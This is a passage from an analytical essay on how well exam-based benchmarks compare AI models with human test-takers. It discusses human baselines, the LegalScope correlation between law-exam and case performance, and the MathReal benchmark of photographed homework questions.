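Here αᵢ is the question's baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the mark depends on the ability, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers estimate α and λ separately from people's answers and from models' answers. If the estimates differ significantly, equal total marks don't indicate equal ability.

The mirror question from the first section shows how this could go wrong. Suppose pupils who understand reflection get the diagram version right 90% of the time, and a version that states the angle in words 95% of the time. A model might get the worded version right every time but the diagram version only half the time, because it misreads the marked angle. It would average 75%, against the pupils' 92.5%. It would be a mistake to attribute that gap to a weaker grasp of reflection, since the model applies the law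 at least as well as the pupils do when the angle is stated in words.

Studies of how models answer individual questions suggest that this happens in practice. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 language models with human test-takers in three subjects, looking at how the models spread their probability over the answer options and whether the same questions were hard for both. None of the models was reliable enough to replace people in a pilot study. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the order of question difficulty seen in humans, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

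A score profile similar to that of human test-takers can also be misleading. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) gave models 184 questions from the 2022 edition of Brazil's ENEM exam. Like Brazilian students, the models did better in languages and humanities than in mathematics and natural sciences. But the researchers thought it unrealistic to attribute both sets of scores to the same causes, and suggested that the models struggled with long chains of reasoning. Those models are long out of date, and the resemblance didn't last. In *Humanity's First Exam*, logical deduction was among the hardest categories for people and the easiest for models.

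Takami and colleagues found differences of this kind in the Japanese assessment. The models had mixed results on three science questions that many pupils also missed, which the researchers attribute to differences in reading diagrams and scales. Most models failed a mathematics question that depends on a histogram. On the Japanese paper, they did especially badly on a question that shows a handwritten character and asks why it looks unbalanced, which requires judging the spacing of its strokes. The researchers conclude that the models rely on cues in the language and don't reliably use the visual methods that pupils use. This is a reasonable suspicion, but 20 multiple-choice questions are too few to establish it. Models can also answer correctly without the tested ability by using clues in the answer options or recalling memorised solutions.

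One good reply to Sühr and colleagues is that ranking models against each other doesn't require comparing them with people. This is true, but it gives up the comparison that made exams attractive, and the ranking still depends on what the exam happens to contain. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. There is no reason to think that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

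The other reply is that the same ability may not be necessary. If exam scores accurately predicted which models do good work, an employer choosing a model wouldn't need to know why. That makes the fourth premise the most important in practice, and researchers can test it directly.

### Which people the models are compared with

Comparisons with people depend on the third premise, but they also depend on who the people were.

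| Benchmark | Human score | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 60.3% | Paid online workers |
| ScienceQA | 88.4% | Paid online workers |
| MMMU-Pro | 80.8% | An estimate from experts' answers to the older MMMU |
| Japan's National Assessment | Science 49.7%, mathematics 52.0%, Japanese 69.3% | All 928,509 pupils who sat it |

The human score on ScienceQA, 88.4%, is surprisingly low for adults, given that most of the questions are for grades 3 to 8. Careless work, unfamiliar school vocabulary and odd questions could all have contributed. A model that scores higher has outperformed a group of online workers on exercises meant for children. Likewise, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 84.9% on MathVista, almost 25 points above the human score, but that doesn't show that it would outscore a mathematics student.

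No expert took MMMU-Pro. Yue and colleagues decided that a new human test would take too much time and money, so they reused the experts' answers from MMMU, for which the experts had to write out their working. If an answer lacked detailed working, the researchers replaced it with a random pick from MMMU-Pro's longer list of options. They assumed that experts would do equally well with photographed questions, so the human score is 80.8% in both settings.

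Part of this is well founded. After the text-only filter, the experts scored 82.1% with four options, almost the same as their 82.6% on the MMMU validation set, while GPT-4o's score fell by more than 4 points. The filter evidently removed questions that were easy for models but not especially easy for people. The estimate is probably a little high, though, because it assumes that no expert would have chosen one of the new wrong options or misread a photo.

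The 80.8% is the middle of three estimates, which run from 73.0% for the weaker experts to 85.4% for the stronger ones. GPT-5's 78.4% falls within that range, so whether it counts as below expert level depends on which experts it is compared with. The difference between GPT-5 and the middle estimate is too small to support a strong conclusion.

Japan's figures are by far the best of the four, since they come from every pupil who sat the paper and have almost no sampling error. They also allow a comparison on the whole paper, including the written answers, which human markers scored. GPT-5 got about 83% of the science questions right, 82% in mathematics and 61% in Japanese. It was more than 30 points above the average pupil in science and about 30 above in mathematics, but 8 points below in Japanese, which had only nine questions.

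The figures describe an average 14- or 15-year-old, however, and some pupils may not have tried very hard. The assessment is meant to guide education policy and teaching, so it probably matters less to a pupil than an entrance exam would. Almost a fifth left the proof question about even numbers blank, and we can't tell from the published totals whether they all found it too hard or some didn't try. Hardalov and colleagues claim that exam questions make a model's results comparable to a top student's, but that comparison would need top students' scores, which a national average doesn't provide.

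### Does the score predict performance outside exams?

Few researchers have checked this directly. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did so for law, using only text. It tested 28 models (some the same model at different reasoning settings) on 861 questions from legal exams in the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models also had to argue 138 legal issues from 56 real Chinese court judgments, once for the court's decision and once against it, which made 276 prompts. A version of GPT-5.5 marked all the answers, and lawyers marked a sample.

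Across the 28 models, exam scores and case scores had a correlation of 0.817, so exam scores account for about two thirds of the variation in case scores. At first sight, this strongly supports the fourth premise.

Much of the correlation comes from the weak models, though. It falls to 0.72 without Llama 3.1 8B, which came last on both tests. Among the 14 models with the highest exam scores, it is only about 0.25, calculated from the published results. Correlations shrink when the range of scores narrows, but anyone choosing a model for serious legal work will be choosing among those top models. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost level on the exams, with 85.6 and 85.2 points out of 100, but scored 82.9 and 73.3 on the cases. GLM-5.3 scored about ten points lower than both on the exams but slightly higher on the cases, at 83.1.

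The marking could be at fault. The AI judge's scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.910 with the lawyers' scores on exam questions, but only 0.312 on the cases. The judge, GPT-5.5, ranked itself first on the cases with 92.8. The lawyers gave it 77.9 and scored several other models higher, including Gemini 3 Flash at its low reasoning setting, which got 85.4 from them and 73.3 from the judge. Han and colleagues hid the models' names from the judge, but it may still have favoured answers in its own style.

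If the lawyers' marks replace the judge's, the correlation with exam scores is again about 0.81 for all the models, and about 0.54 for the top 14. The exams may therefore predict real legal ability better than the automatic marks suggest. The lawyers marked only ten case prompts per model, so this is far from certain.

The exams also didn't test whether models could find the relevant laws. The researchers tested this in the case prompts by leaving out the laws that the court had cited. Models scored lower on choosing relevant law (66.9 on average) than on the validity of their arguments (72.6), and the lawyers also gave lower marks for choosing law. Even these prompts still differ a fair amount from a lawyer's job, because the models worked from short summaries rather than full case files.

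### MathReal: questions that users photographed

The most obvious use of exam questions with images outside exams is homework. Pupils photograph a question and ask a model for help. *MATHREAL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 of these photos. The questions come from textbooks and printed exercises as well as exam papers. They are authentic in a way that the questions in most exam benchmarks are not, because someone sent each photo to an online service.

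The researchers started with 1.5 million photos users had uploaded and used an automatic classifier to keep mathematics questions with figures. They then kept a photo only if GPT-4o and two other vision-language models each classified it as showing one complete question with an essential figure. People reviewed the remaining photos, typed out the text, described the figures and wrote the answers. The collection is probably somewhat easier than what users really send, because this filtering would have removed photos that the three models couldn't interpret.

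Some of the photos are blurred, dark, tilted or curved, and others include glare, print from the reverse side or a pupil's handwriting. The researchers labelled 14 types of fault in all. Only 104 of the questions are multiple choice, so guessing barely affects the scores, and 1,171 have several parts.

Feng and colleagues tested 40 vision-language models on 480 of the questions. They also tested four text-only models, which received the typed question and a written description of the figure. The table shows a selection of the results. The first score gives credit for each correct part of a question, and the second gives credit only if every part is correct.

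| Model | Input | Credit for parts (%) | Whole question right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | Photo | 53.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Photo | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| o3 | Photo | 35.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o | Photo | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | Photo | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4 | Photo | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Typed text and description | 53.8 | 41.2 |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them. But how their scores changed with the input is still informative.

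The evaluation had six settings. In the main one, the model received only the photo. In another, it had to transcribe the question and solve it in one go. In two others, it first wrote its own transcription, with or without a description of the figure, and then received that text together with the photo. In the last two, it received a person's transcription, again with or without a description.

Grok 4 scored 5.4% from the photo alone and gained little from its own transcription. With a person's transcription it scored 57.7%, more than any model managed from photos alone. If the benchmark had supplied typed text, as many exam benchmarks do, Grok 4 would have looked like a strong mathematics model, even though it would have been nearly useless to a pupil photographing questions with a phone. The 5.4% could also mean that there was a problem with how the images reached the model. Gemini 2.5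 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.3% with its own transcription, and to 61.9% with its own description as well. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same two steps lowered the score from 16.5% to 15.6% and then 13.5%, presumably because its transcriptions contained mistakes.

To isolate the effect of the camera, the researchers found clean versions of 175 of the images, and most models scored clearly higher on them. Llama 4 Maverick gained 12.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8, or roughly 21 questions each. Rotation lowered some models' scores sharply but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Counting only fully correct answers, however, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro scored 21 points higher on unblurred photos than on the clean versions. The researchers suggest that its training included many phone photos.

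Another possible reason is the handwriting. Marks on the figure and pupils' written answers slightly helped both Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers note that such marks can point to the important part of a figure or give away part of the solution. This would count as a leak in an exam benchmark, but it is normal in homework help, because pupils often photograph a question they have already started.

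Poor photos explain only part of the low scores. DeepSeek-R1 had no photos to misread and still got just over half of the credit. Among 100 wrong answers from each of the two best photo-based models, misread text and figures accounted for 41% of Doubao's errors and 47% of Gemini's, and faulty reasoning accounted for 40% and 36%. Marking may also have lowered the scores. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, compared every answer with the key, and 71% of the questions ask for constructed responses, which are the hardest kind to mark.

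Testing models on real exam questions and testing them in real use can therefore produce quite different rankings. MathReal is closer to real use than the exam benchmarks, but doesn't cover all of it. Feng and colleagues mention that these models could explain solutions and check pupils' work in schools. The benchmark scores only the answers, so a model that gives a pupil a bare number gets as much credit as one that explains how to find it.
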